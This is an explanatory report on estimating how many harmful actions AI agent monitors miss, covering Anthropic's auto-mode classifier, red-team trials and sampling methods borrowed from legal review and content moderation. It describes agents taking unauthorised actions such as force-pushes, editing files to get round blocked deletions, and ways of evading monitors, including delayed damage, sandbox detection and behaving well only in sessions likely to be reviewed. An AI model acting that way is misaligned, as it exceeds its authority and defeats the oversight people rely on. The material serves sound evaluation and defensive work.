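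Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it is also an imprecise one. It corresponds to 9 misses out of 52. The method used earlier for the five planted transcripts gives a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 30%, so the classifier might miss one overeager action in twelve or nearly one in three. (The first-stage figure of 6.6% would be 3.4 misses, so Anthropic may have averaged over several runs, and the interval is approximate.)

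A larger problem is that the test included only overeager actions that someone had noticed. In each of the 52 cases, an employee had refused the action when asked, or it had been flagged afterwards. If actions that nobody noticed are also harder for the classifier to recognise, its true miss rate is above 17%.

Auto mode also reduces the supply of new test cases, because people who no longer see permission requests can't refuse them. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic staff as saying that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

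In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to shared code), and the classifier could treat this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

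### Ambiguous requests and hidden effects

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests written to be ambiguous, such as one to cancel some old jobs on a system where similar jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these affected things the user had not authorised it to touch. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142, or 81%.

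Of those 115 misses, 51 were file edits, which the classifier never saw. Often the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored files, so it edited the project file that listed them. The classifier missed 64 (70%) of the other 91 unauthorised actions, all of which it checked. It also blocked 32% of the harmless actions it checked.

Ji and colleagues caution that these figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because the researchers chose cases close to the boundary of what the user had allowed. Their set-up also made file edits unusually dangerous, since the project folder contained files that stood in for live systems. In an ordinary project, a developer can usually restore an edited file, but that protection depends on someone reviewing the edits before they take effect.

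Even when the classifier reads a command, the text may not show what the command will do. For example, *make clean* runs whatever instructions the project has stored under that name. It may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, but the classifier would receive the same two words in both cases.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a harmful tool. With auto mode, 63% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 72% when the agent ran without any approval. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the result doesn't measure the classifier Anthropic deploys. However, any model would find it hard to detect harm that doesn't appear in the text it reads.

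Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with no network access, then gives an AI approver a short report of what the command did. If the approver objects, Caper undoes the changes. When they replaced Claude Code's classifier with Caper, harm fell to 7%. A malicious tool could still evade Caper by detecting the isolated copy and doing no harm there, or by delaying its damage. The tests didn't include attackers of this kind.

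Anthropic acknowledged in May 2026 that any probabilistic defence will sometimes miss. It puts much of its effort into restricting what an agent can reach, so that a wrongly approved action can do less damage.

### How closely people read permission requests

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends partly on what the classifier replaces. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests. Careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were safe, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

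Developers' own accounts are more direct evidence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

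Anthropic measured the effect in the trial mentioned earlier, in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

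The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed only 6 that a tester refused. The other cells of the table can be calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
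| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table suggests that a company would gain little by keeping both checks. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands the classifier caught (137 of 937), but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The return was poor mainly because the testers caught so little overall. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 missed commands, and the total would have reached only 90.5%. They did worse than that, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise. Shared errors like this also occur between AI models. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, one or two of them might account for all 116 misses,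 and the 5.2% might not apply to other commands.

Testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in the session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' drop is good evidence of fatigue if the vendor chose at random when the dangerous command appeared. If it appeared after a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 requests would be the fastest clickers, who may have been careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't specify how the vendor chose the timing.

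### Limits of the comparison

Anthropic commissioned the study and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of this size, but it is unclear whether the test resembles real work.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose and knew less about which commands were normal for the project. A developer with a live customer database might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. Each session contained only one planted command, so the study can't show whether catching a dangerous command makes someone more alert afterwards.

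The choice of commands probably favoured the classifier. The commands were clearly dangerous, while the classifier's main weakness in March was judging whether a user had consented to an action, which users know directly. Someone who asks an agent to clean up a PR knows whether they meant it to overwrite the shared history. A trial with ambiguous commands, in which people worked on their own projects, might find a smaller gap.

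The study also does not report false positive rates for either side, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The classifier's false positive rate of 0.4% in March makes overblocking unlikely, but Anthropic has changed the classifier since then.

Counts of blocked actions can't show whether the classifier is effective. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's blog, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is effective. But with a 0.4% false positive rate, about 10% of sessions would include a block even if the agents never attempted anything dangerous and each session had only 26 checked actions.

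Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

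These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would appear in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so manual approval would look slightly safer.

Users also choose their mode. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode to work on production infrastructure, where mistakes do the most damage. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual approval is the better check. Using a model as the grader could also bias the results, because harm that both the classifier and the grader miss would be counted as no harm.

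Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The study supports the narrower claim that auto mode catches more of the obvious dangers than people do when clicking through a long series of requests.

### Testing with attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen

A developer that has seen the test attacks can fix the classifier for those attacks and leave it just as weak against others. Apollo Research guarded against this in a two-week trial of auto mode by keeping some of its attacks secret.

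Apollo inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and looked for ones that the classifier allowed. It gave Anthropic a set of these successful attacks, along with recommendations. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public.

Apollo retested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and secret attacks combined, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

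The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the results on the secret set are better evidence of a general improvement. If the old classifier had also missed 12% of the secret attacks, the new one would miss half of that 12% plus 2% of the other 88%, or just under 8% in total. This is close to the combined 7%, so the improvement seems to extend beyond the examples Anthropic was given.

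The miss rates come from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the methods and lessons but gives no miss rates. Apollo also sells its own monitor. Apollo's attacks were synthetic and built to find weaknesses, so Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate on real traffic.

Secret attacks become less useful once the tester tells the developer why they worked, so later tests need new ones. Apollo Research plans to run further campaigns when developers release new versions of their monitors or when more capable models raise the risk.

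Secret attacks don't necessarily test the monitor. Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode off, so the agents were resisting nearly all the attacks without help and the classifier had almost nothing to catch. Apollo avoided this problem by writing the harmful action into the session record, so the classifier had to judge it even if a real agent would have resisted the attack.

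## Sampling the documents that a legal review discarded

A random sample of what a monitor passed can contain misconduct that nobody thought to plant in a test. American lawyers have for years checked document searches in a similar way, by sampling the documents the search discarded, and judges have ruled on how large the sample should be and who should read it.

### How the elusion test arose

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A large company may hold millions of emails, so its lawyers use software to pick out the ones that are likely to be relevant, read those, and hand over what qualifies. Some software searches for keywords, while *technology-assisted review* learns from documents that lawyers have already labelled. Nobody reads most of what the software discards. The other side never sees it, and the company may benefit if it includes a damaging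 email.

*Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched for documents about a train accident in the San Francisco Bay Area. They kept searching until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found only 20%. Because 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, reading those documents gave them no sign of how many they had missed. Reviewers who read only what a monitor flags likewise can't see how much it missed.

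The remedy is to read some of the discarded documents, which lawyers call the *null set*. The share of them that is relevant is called *elusion*. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, the plaintiffs asked for a random sample of the null set. The defendants offered only to discuss more search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that certain categories of documents were missing. This would have been little help with documents the plaintiffs had no reason to suspect were missing. Judge Iain Johnston ordered the sample in August 2018. According to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g) in a Keyword Search* (2018), he treated it as part of the reasonable effort that federal rules require, even for an ordinary keyword search.

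### The protocol in the Broiler Chicken case

A judge in the same federal district had approved a more elaborate test that January. The plaintiffs in that lawsuit, as JD Supra's *What Is TAR?* recounts, accused chicken producers of limiting production together to keep prices up. Magistrate Judge Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*, ordered each party to test its own search once it believed it had found substantially everything. The party had to draw three random samples:

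- 500 documents that its review had marked relevant
- 500 documents that a person had read and marked irrelevant
- 2,000 documents that the software had excluded, so that nobody had read them

If a party used only human reviewers, it drew 500 relevant documents and 2,500 rejected ones, so people faced the same test as software.

The party then mixed the 3,000 documents together and gave them to a lawyer who knew the case well. This lawyer could not be told which pile a document came from or how anyone had labelled it before. For each pile, multiplying its size by the share of its sample that the lawyer marked relevant gives an estimate of the relevant documents in it. Estimated recall is then

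found / (found + rejected by people + excluded by software)

where each term counts relevant documents only. The other side received this estimate, the lawyer's decision on every sampled document, and copies of any relevant documents that the search had missed, apart from legally privileged ones. If the two sides couldn't agree on whether the search was complete, a special master (an expert appointed by the court) would decide. The special master was Maura Grossman, so the 2020 chapter, which recommends a version of this protocol, is partly an assessment of its author's own work.

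The second review is blind because a lawyer who knows that a document came from the discards will expect it to be irrelevant. The lawyer also works for the side whose review is being tested, and that side would prefer to find no misses. Grossman and Cormack write that knowing where a document came from influences reviewers whatever their motives, and that even the order of the documents can influence them.

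Mixing in documents that the search found also protects the recall estimate from a lawyer who is too strict. If the lawyer rejects 30% of the relevant documents in every pile, the estimates for found and missed documents both shrink by 30%, and the recall estimate stays the same. A company could get the same protection by mixing flagged and unflagged transcripts before a blind review. The protection is only partial if the monitor's misses are also harder for people to recognise, because the reviewer will then undercount them more than the flagged transcripts.

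Gilbert's order described a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but neither necessary nor sufficient for one. The parties also had to consider whether the missed documents were important or only repeated what the search had found. The range is low because lawyers disagree about relevance. Grossman and Cormack report that when two equally competent teams review the same documents, each marks as relevant at most about 70% of the documents the other marked. A careful search may therefore score only 70% when another careful lawyer checks it. The range is a poor guide for monitors because a single missed act of sabotage could be serious, whereas missing one of several similar emails may not matter much to a lawsuit.

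A party could also use keywords to shrink the pool of documents before the review began, and the protocol did not count relevant documents lost at that point as misses. If keywords had removed half of the relevant documents, a review with an estimated recall of 80% would have found only 40% of them. Grossman and Cormack's later version adds a sample of 1,600 documents that keywords excluded. For AI agents, the equivalent mistake would be to sample only the activity that the monitor received.

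### A million documents, 15 misses in the sample

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents and hands over 100,000, of which 80,000 are relevant. A random sample of 1,500 from the other 900,000 contains 15 relevant documents. Elusion is 1%, which implies about 9,000 missed documents, and estimated recall is

80,000 / (80,000 + 9,000) = 90%

The estimate rests on only 15 documents. The method used earlier for the five planted transcripts gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.56% to 1.64% for elusion. That is roughly 5,000 to 14,800 missed documents, so recall is between about 84% and 94%. The recall range is slightly wider in practice because the 80,000, treated here as exact, is also an estimate.

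An elusion of 1% means little on its own, as does the share of harmless actions among those a monitor passed. Grossman and Cormack point out that if only 1% of the documents are relevant, a review that discards everything also has an elusion of 1%.

A low elusion rate was central to a 2023 patent dispute, *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*. Deal Genius had read a sample of 2,397 documents from a null set of about 590,000 and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The null set had grown to about 660,000 by the time the special master, Favro, applied this rate to it. He estimated that some 530 relevant documents remained, about ten times the 54 that Deal Genius had just handed over. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the 95% interval for this estimate is wide, from about 70 to 2,000.

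Samples of about 2,400 documents are common because online calculators give that number for a margin of error of 2%. Grossman and Cormack warn that the margin is 2% of the whole pile. In the original null set, that would be about 12,000 documents, so the margin is almost useless for judging a search that produced 54.

The other company, O2COOL, then proposed one more search of the null set, using words for a neck fan and two people's names. It returned 28 documents, all relevant, and none of them had been in the sample. Favro took this as a reason to doubt the elusion test. But the sample contained only 0.4% of the null set, and a perfectly random sample of that size would have an 89% chance of missing all 28. Random sampling is a good way to estimate how many relevant documents were missed, but a poor way to find particular ones.

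Grossman and Cormack therefore recommend adding targeted searches when relevant documents are rare and someone can guess what the missing ones look like. For example, searching for mass deletions in the transcripts that Anthropic's filter dropped would probably have found the two incidents described earlier much faster than reading transcripts at random. But a targeted search can't provide an estimate of the total number of misses, because it covers only the kinds someone thought of.

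Favro also pointed out that Deal Genius had exported two employees' entire mailboxes, including years irrelevant to the case. The extra emails lowered the elusion rate even though the search found nothing more. An AI company could make its monitor look better in the same way by counting every harmless file an agent reads as an action correctly passed. It would be harder to lower the estimated number of misses this way than the rate.

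### The same test on an AI screen

Li, Sha and Chen (2026), in *TensorBound*, used this kind of sample to check AI models. They searched 7,509 candidate records for public reports of a particular type of software bug. Two AI reviews judged each record separately, and a third settled disagreements. The models excluded 6,729 records and passed 780, and people later confirmed 264 of those 780 as bugs of the right type.

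The researchers then drew 600 of the exclusions at random. Two people read all 600 without seeing the models' decisions or each other's. After resolving their disagreements, they counted four missed bugs. This implies about 45 misses among all the exclusions and a recall of 85%, with a 95% interval of 70% to 95%.

The researchers drew the 600 in three batches of 200, which contained zero, three and one missed bugs. If they had stopped after the first batch, they would have estimated recall at 100%. The second batch alone would have given an estimate of 72%.

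Their pass mark was also lenient. They had decided in advance that the screen would pass if they could show that at least 95% of exclusions were correct, which allowed up to 21 missed bugs in the sample. But 21 would have implied about 235 misses overall and a recall of only 53%. They found four misses, which meant that 99.3% of exclusions were correct, but this sounds much better than the 85% recall calculated from the same four misses.

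### When the sample finds nothing

If misses are rare enough, reviewers will usually find none. Suppose they read *n* items chosen at random from a very large pile, and the true share of harmful items is *p*. Each item has a chance of 1 − *p* of being harmless, so the chance that all *n* are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

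(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,500 clean documents, the upper limit is 0.2%. In a null set of 900,000, that still allows 1,800 missed documents. (Grossman and Cormack give a limit of 0.23% for 1,600 clean documents, slightly above 3/*n*, because they use a two-sided interval. This puts only 2.5% in the upper tail and changes the 3 to about 3.7.)

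Ruling out a rate of one harmful action in 100,000 takes about 300,000 reviews that all find nothing harmful. At the 12 reviews an hour assumed earlier, that is 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person.

Rates this low matter when agents take a million actions a day. On Day A in the earlier example, the monitor flagged 9 harmful actions and passed about 990,000 actions. To be 95% sure that it caught at least half of the harmful ones, reviewers would have to rule out ten or more misses, or about one in every 100,000 passed actions. They would need to review about 256,000 passed actions and find no harmful ones. This is fewer than the rate alone would suggest, because the sample is a large share of the passed actions. To be 95% sure that the monitor passed no harmful actions, they would have to review 95% of the actions it passed.

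A company could spread the work over a year, at about 820 reviews a day. That would keep nine people busy, which a leading AI company could afford. But a clean result would show only that the monitor had missed fewer than ten actions a day on average, and the company would probably have changed both its agents and its monitor during that year. The average could also hide a few weeks in which the monitor missed many more.

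Ruling out common misconduct takes far fewer sessions. 150 clean sessions are enough to rule out a rate of 2%, which is about the rate of severe misreporting in Zhang's coding sessions. For rarer violations, content platforms reduce the reviewing needed by sampling suspicious items more heavily and correcting for labelling errors.

### Reviewers who miss things

The 3/*n* rule assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful item they read. If they recognise only a share *s*, a randomly chosen item has a chance of *p* × *s* of being harmful and recognised. Replacing *p* with *p* × *s* in the equation and solving for *n* gives

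*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p* × *s*)

The table gives the number of clean reviews needed to rule out different rates with 95% confidence.

| Rate to rule out | Reviewer catches all | Reviewer catches 80% | Reviewer catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 374,000 | about 599,000 |

A reviewer who misses half the harmful items roughly doubles the work, whatever the rate.

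Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, applied this reasoning to agent transcripts. They were looking for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as a task in which the agent can simply look up the answer. To rule out a flaw in 5% or more of transcripts, they planned on about 75 clean transcripts if people did the reading and about 120 if an AI scanner did. They assumed a recall of 80% for people and 50% for scanners. (They also give 199 transcripts as enough to rule out 2.5% at a recall of 50%. The formula gives 239, and 199 is the figure for 3%.)

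The researchers ran two AI models as scanners for four types of flaw and compared the results with human judgments. In five of the eight combinations, recall was below the 50% they considered a cautious assumption. It ranged from 93% for one model looking for guessable answers to 17% for the other looking for broken tools. At 17% recall, 120 clean transcripts rule out only flaw rates above about 14%. The 17% is itself uncertain, with an interval from zero to 46%, because the comparison included so few real examples of broken tools.

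A reviewer's recall is difficult to measure when the flaw is rare. Mohl and colleagues calculate that estimating a recall of 85% to within 8.5 percentage points takes about 100 confirmed examples. Collecting that many means reading about 1,000 transcripts if one in ten has the flaw, and about ten million if one in 100,000 does. The team found it hard to reach 100 even after oversampling transcripts that the scanners had flagged. Estimating *s* by planting known bad transcripts in the sample takes much less work.

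Testing the reviewer with planted transcripts can still overestimate *s*, because *s* is the reviewer's recall on only the harmful items that the monitor missed. If the same tricks fool both the monitor and the reviewer, *s* could be close to zero, and a clean sample would be very weak evidence that the monitor missed few harmful items.

### Why nobody should be able to predict the sample

These formulas work only if every item in the pile has the same chance of selection. Suppose the sampling skips a tenth of the traffic, and all the harmful actions are in that tenth. Reviewers could read a million actions from the rest and find nothing, but the 3/*n* limit would apply only to the part they sampled.

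The party under test must also not be able to choose a convenient sample. In both the Broiler Chicken protocol and the Deal Genius dispute, each company drew the sample from its own documents. Suppose so many relevant documents remain that a random sample has only a 5% chance of containing none. A company that secretly drew 14 samples would have a 51% chance of getting at least one clean sample to report. Gilbert's order gave the other side a list of every sampled document, so it could check the lawyer's decisions but not whether the company had drawn other samples first. An outsider could prevent such redrawing by supplying the random numbers.

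Li and colleagues also fixed the AI models' decisions before drawing their sample. This order matters because a company that draws the sample first can correct the monitor's mistakes on only the sampled items. They did not publish which records they sampled, so although outsiders can check their arithmetic, they can't check how the sample was drawn.

An agent that could tell which sessions people would read might behave well in those and misbehave in others. Lawyers don't have this problem with old emails, which can't change in response to a test. Reading every hundredth session, or only sessions above a certain length, would give the agent a pattern to learn. The agent would find it much harder to evade review if the company drew the sample at random after the sessions had ended, from records that the agent can't alter. The possibility of a random check may also discourage misconduct, an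 idea that researchers tested on pollution auditors in Gujarat.

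## Measuring rare violations on a content platform

Ruling out very rare misconduct by reading randomly chosen items can take hundreds of thousands of reviews. Content platforms have the same problem, because only a tiny share of what people see breaks the rules. Pinterest, an image-sharing website, has measured that share every day for over a year. It samples suspicious images more heavily than others, has an AI model label the sample, and has people check the model's labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Dobi and colleagues work at Pinterest, which keeps the actual rates confidential, so most of their figures are relative or come from simulations.

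Dobi and colleagues measure *prevalence*, the share of all views on a given day that went to content violating a policy. Facebook (2019) used a similar measure and compared it to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. User complaints would be a cheaper source of information, but Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed complaints. One possible reason is that people don't report violating content they went looking for.

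### Sampling suspicious items more heavily

Other models at Pinterest already give images a risk score. In each draw for the daily sample, an image's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives even an image with a score near zero some chance of being sampled. If an image has no score yet, Pinterest fills in a typical one. The AI labeller then reads the written policy and decides whether each sampled image violates it. It labels between 10,000 and 100,000 images a day for each policy area.

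This sample contains 6 to 11 times as many violations as one drawn by views alone, so its raw share of violations is far too high. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by counting each sampled item as one divided by its chance of selection.

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 sessions, and its monitor rates 100 of them as suspicious. Reviewers read a random half of the suspicious sessions and a random 5% of the other 900. They find 10 harmful sessions among the 50 suspicious ones and one among the 45 others. Harmful sessions therefore make up 11 of the 95 they read, or 12%. But each suspicious session they read represents 2 sessions, and each of the others represents 20. The estimated number of harmful sessions is therefore 10 × 2 + 1 × 20 = 40, or 4% of all sessions.

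In general,

estimated number of harmful items = Σ *yᵢ* / *πᵢ*

where the sum runs over the sampled items, *yᵢ* is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, and *πᵢ* is the item's chance of selection. A harmful item enters the sample with probability *πᵢ* and then counts as 1/*πᵢ*, so on average it contributes exactly 1. Pinterest makes the same adjustment to views and divides the estimated views of violating images by the estimated views of all images.

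The estimate is right on average even if the risk scores are poor. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores much less accurate in a simulation, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true rate on average, though the 95% interval became 63% wider. A company could use its monitor's suspicion scores to choose which transcripts people read, even if it doesn't fully trust the monitor. But every transcript must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected. This requirement is a statistical reason for thezvi's proposal to give every agent output some chance of being checked.

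### When a few items carry most of the weight

In the example, the one harmful session from the unsuspicious group accounts for half of the estimated total. The estimate would have been 20 if reviewers had happened to pick a harmless session instead, and 60 if they had picked a second harmful one.

The *effective sample size* is a rough measure of how much precision uneven weights cost. With *aᵢ* for the weight of each sampled item, it is

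(Σ *aᵢ*)² / Σ *aᵢ*²

The example has 50 weights of 2 and 45 weights of 20, which gives 1,000² / 18,200 ≈ 55. The 95 reviews are equivalent to about 55 equally weighted ones.

Some unevenness in the weights is worth accepting to find more violations. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, using the risk score made the 95% interval 46% narrower than sampling by views alone, even though the effective sample size fell to 43% of the number of labels. Dobi and colleagues then raised the score to the fourth power, which concentrated the sample on the riskiest images. A fifth of the sampled images were violations, but the effective sample size was only about 100. The interval was almost three times as wide as with the plain score because a few low-score images with enormous weights dominated each estimate.

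An agent that fools the monitor would produce this kind of item. Its harmful transcript would get a low score, so it would be unlikely to enter the sample but would count heavily if it did. The estimate would be too low on most days and much too high on a few.

### Why false positives matter more than misses

The AI labeller also makes mistakes, and weighting doesn't correct them. With *θ* for the true rate, *r* for the labeller's recall and *f* for its false positive rate,

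measured rate = *r* × *θ* + *f* × (1 − *θ*)

Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating images, and the labeller has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. Out of a million views, 1,000 go to violating images, and the labeller flags 900 of these. It also flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless views. The measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the flagged views are harmless.

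Lower recall wouldn't bring the measured rate below the true one here. Even if the labeller missed half of all violations, the measured rate would be 0.15%. False positives also make improvements look smaller. If Pinterest halved the true rate to 0.05%, the measured rate would fall by only 24%.

Pinterest therefore tunes the labeller's instructions to minimise false positives while keeping recall acceptable. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI labellers with a single non-expert human reviewer on adult content that experts had labelled. With one set of instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall 22.5 percentage points higher than the human reviewer's, but its false positive rate was 47.7 points higher. With instructions meant to limit false positives, GPT-5 had a recall 10.3 points lower than the human reviewer's and a false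 positive rate 0.5 points lower. GPT-5 would be much better for measuring rare violations.

These rates can't go straight into the formula, because the expert-labelled set contains about as many violations as harmless images and deliberately includes difficult cases. Pinterest also sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, which gives error rates for the images it measures. It retests the labeller on newly added expert labels, to see whether it handles new kinds of content, and on an unchanged set, to detect technical faults. According to Tian and colleagues, replacing the majority vote of three human reviewers with an AI labeller cut costs more than 30-fold, so Pinterest can afford this checking.

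### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

Solving the equation for the true rate gives

*θ* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the example, this gives (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%, which is the true rate. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it when a medical test is imperfect.

Nobody knows *f* exactly. Suppose people check 10,000 harmless images and find that the labeller wrongly flagged 10. The estimate of *f* is then 0.1%, with a 95% interval of 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected rate is 0.16% if *f* is at the low end of that interval and 0.007% if it is at the high end. So even after 10,000 human checks, the corrected rate could vary more than 20-fold.

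With fewer checks, the corrected rate can be negative, which is impossible. One false positive in 1,000 harmless images also gives an estimate of 0.1% for *f*, but *f* could then be as high as 0.56%, which would make the corrected rate −0.4%. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) reports that the estimator often produces negative rates.

This uncertainty was central to a dispute over Covid-19. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 tests (1.5%) were positive. The test had also given positive results for 2 of 401 samples known to be negative, a false positive rate of 0.5%. But the actual false positive rate could plausibly have been 1.5%, which would account for all 50 positives. In *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, Toulis (2020) calculated that the data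 were compatible with any infection rate from 0% to 2%. If the false positive rate was near 0.5%, the range narrowed to 0.7%–1.5%.

The error rates must also come from cases like the ones under study. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, suggest that the largest barrier to using the correction may be a lack of suitable information about error rates. A false positive rate measured on agents' ordinary coding sessions might not apply to their security research, where harmless work can look like an attack.

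Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards and, as a rule of thumb, applies the correction once *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. If the measured rate is 0.1%, that threshold is 0.01%. By the 3/*n* rule, people would need to check about 30,000 harmless images without finding a false positive to be confident that *f* is below the threshold.

It takes less work to deal with false positives by having people reread everything the labeller flagged in the sample. In a random sample of 100,000 views with the rates above, the labeller would flag about 190. People would reject about 100 of those and confirm 90, or 0.09% of the sample. Dividing by the recall of 90% gives 0.1%. An error in the recall matters much less than an error in *f*, unless recall is very low. If recall were really 80%, the correct estimate would be 0.11%. But recall could be far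 lower for agents that try to hide what they do.

When the measured rate of violations rises unexpectedly, Pinterest has the AI label the same images again, and experts review the violations that contributed most to the rise. Dobi and colleagues justify this on the grounds that labelling errors push the measured rate upwards when violations are rare. But experts who review only flagged images can lower the estimate and never raise it. If an AI company investigated only increases in this way, its measured rate of misconduct would drift downwards.

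### Dividing 1,000 reviews between two piles

A company can also decide in advance how many items to review from each group, which is called *stratified sampling*. Suppose a monitor has scored a million items. The high-score pile has 10,000 items, of which 500 (5%) are harmful, and the low-score pile has 990,000, of which 99 (0.01%) are harmful. The company can have people review 1,000 items.

To estimate the total as precisely as possible, the number of reviews for each pile should be proportional to

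*N* × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

where *N* is the size of the pile and *p* is the share of it that is harmful. The square root measures how much items in the pile vary. This rule, called Neyman allocation, gives 2,179 for the high-score pile and 9,899 for the low-score pile, so 82% of the reviews go to the low-score pile. An item there is much less likely to be harmful, but the pile is so large that a small error in its rate changes the total a great deal.

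| High-score reviews | Low-score reviews | Harmful items found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 50 | No estimate for the low-score pile |
| 500 | 500 | 25 | 450 |
| 180 | 820 | 9 | 380 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.6 | 760 |

The last row shows reviews divided in proportion to pile size. Neyman allocation halves the standard error of that approach, but finds less than a fifth of the harmful items that reviewers would find if they read only the high-score pile. It assigns 18% of the reviews to that pile, and they account for about 99% of the harmful items it finds.

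Even with Neyman allocation, the best split for measurement, 1,000 reviews give a poor estimate, with a standard error of 380 on a true total of 599. There is a 92% chance that the 820 low-score reviews find nothing harmful, and even then that pile could contain about 3,600 harmful items. If the monitor flags only the high-score pile, its true recall is 83%, but reviewers who found nothing in the low-score sample couldn't rule out 12%. If they did find one harmful item among the 820, the estimate would count it as about 1,200 harmful items.

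The calculation also uses the harmful share of each pile, which the company doesn't know in advance. If the company assumes that the low-score pile contains no harm, the formula assigns that pile no reviews, and the company will never find out if the assumption is wrong. So it needs to review a minimum number of items from the low-score pile, however low their scores are.

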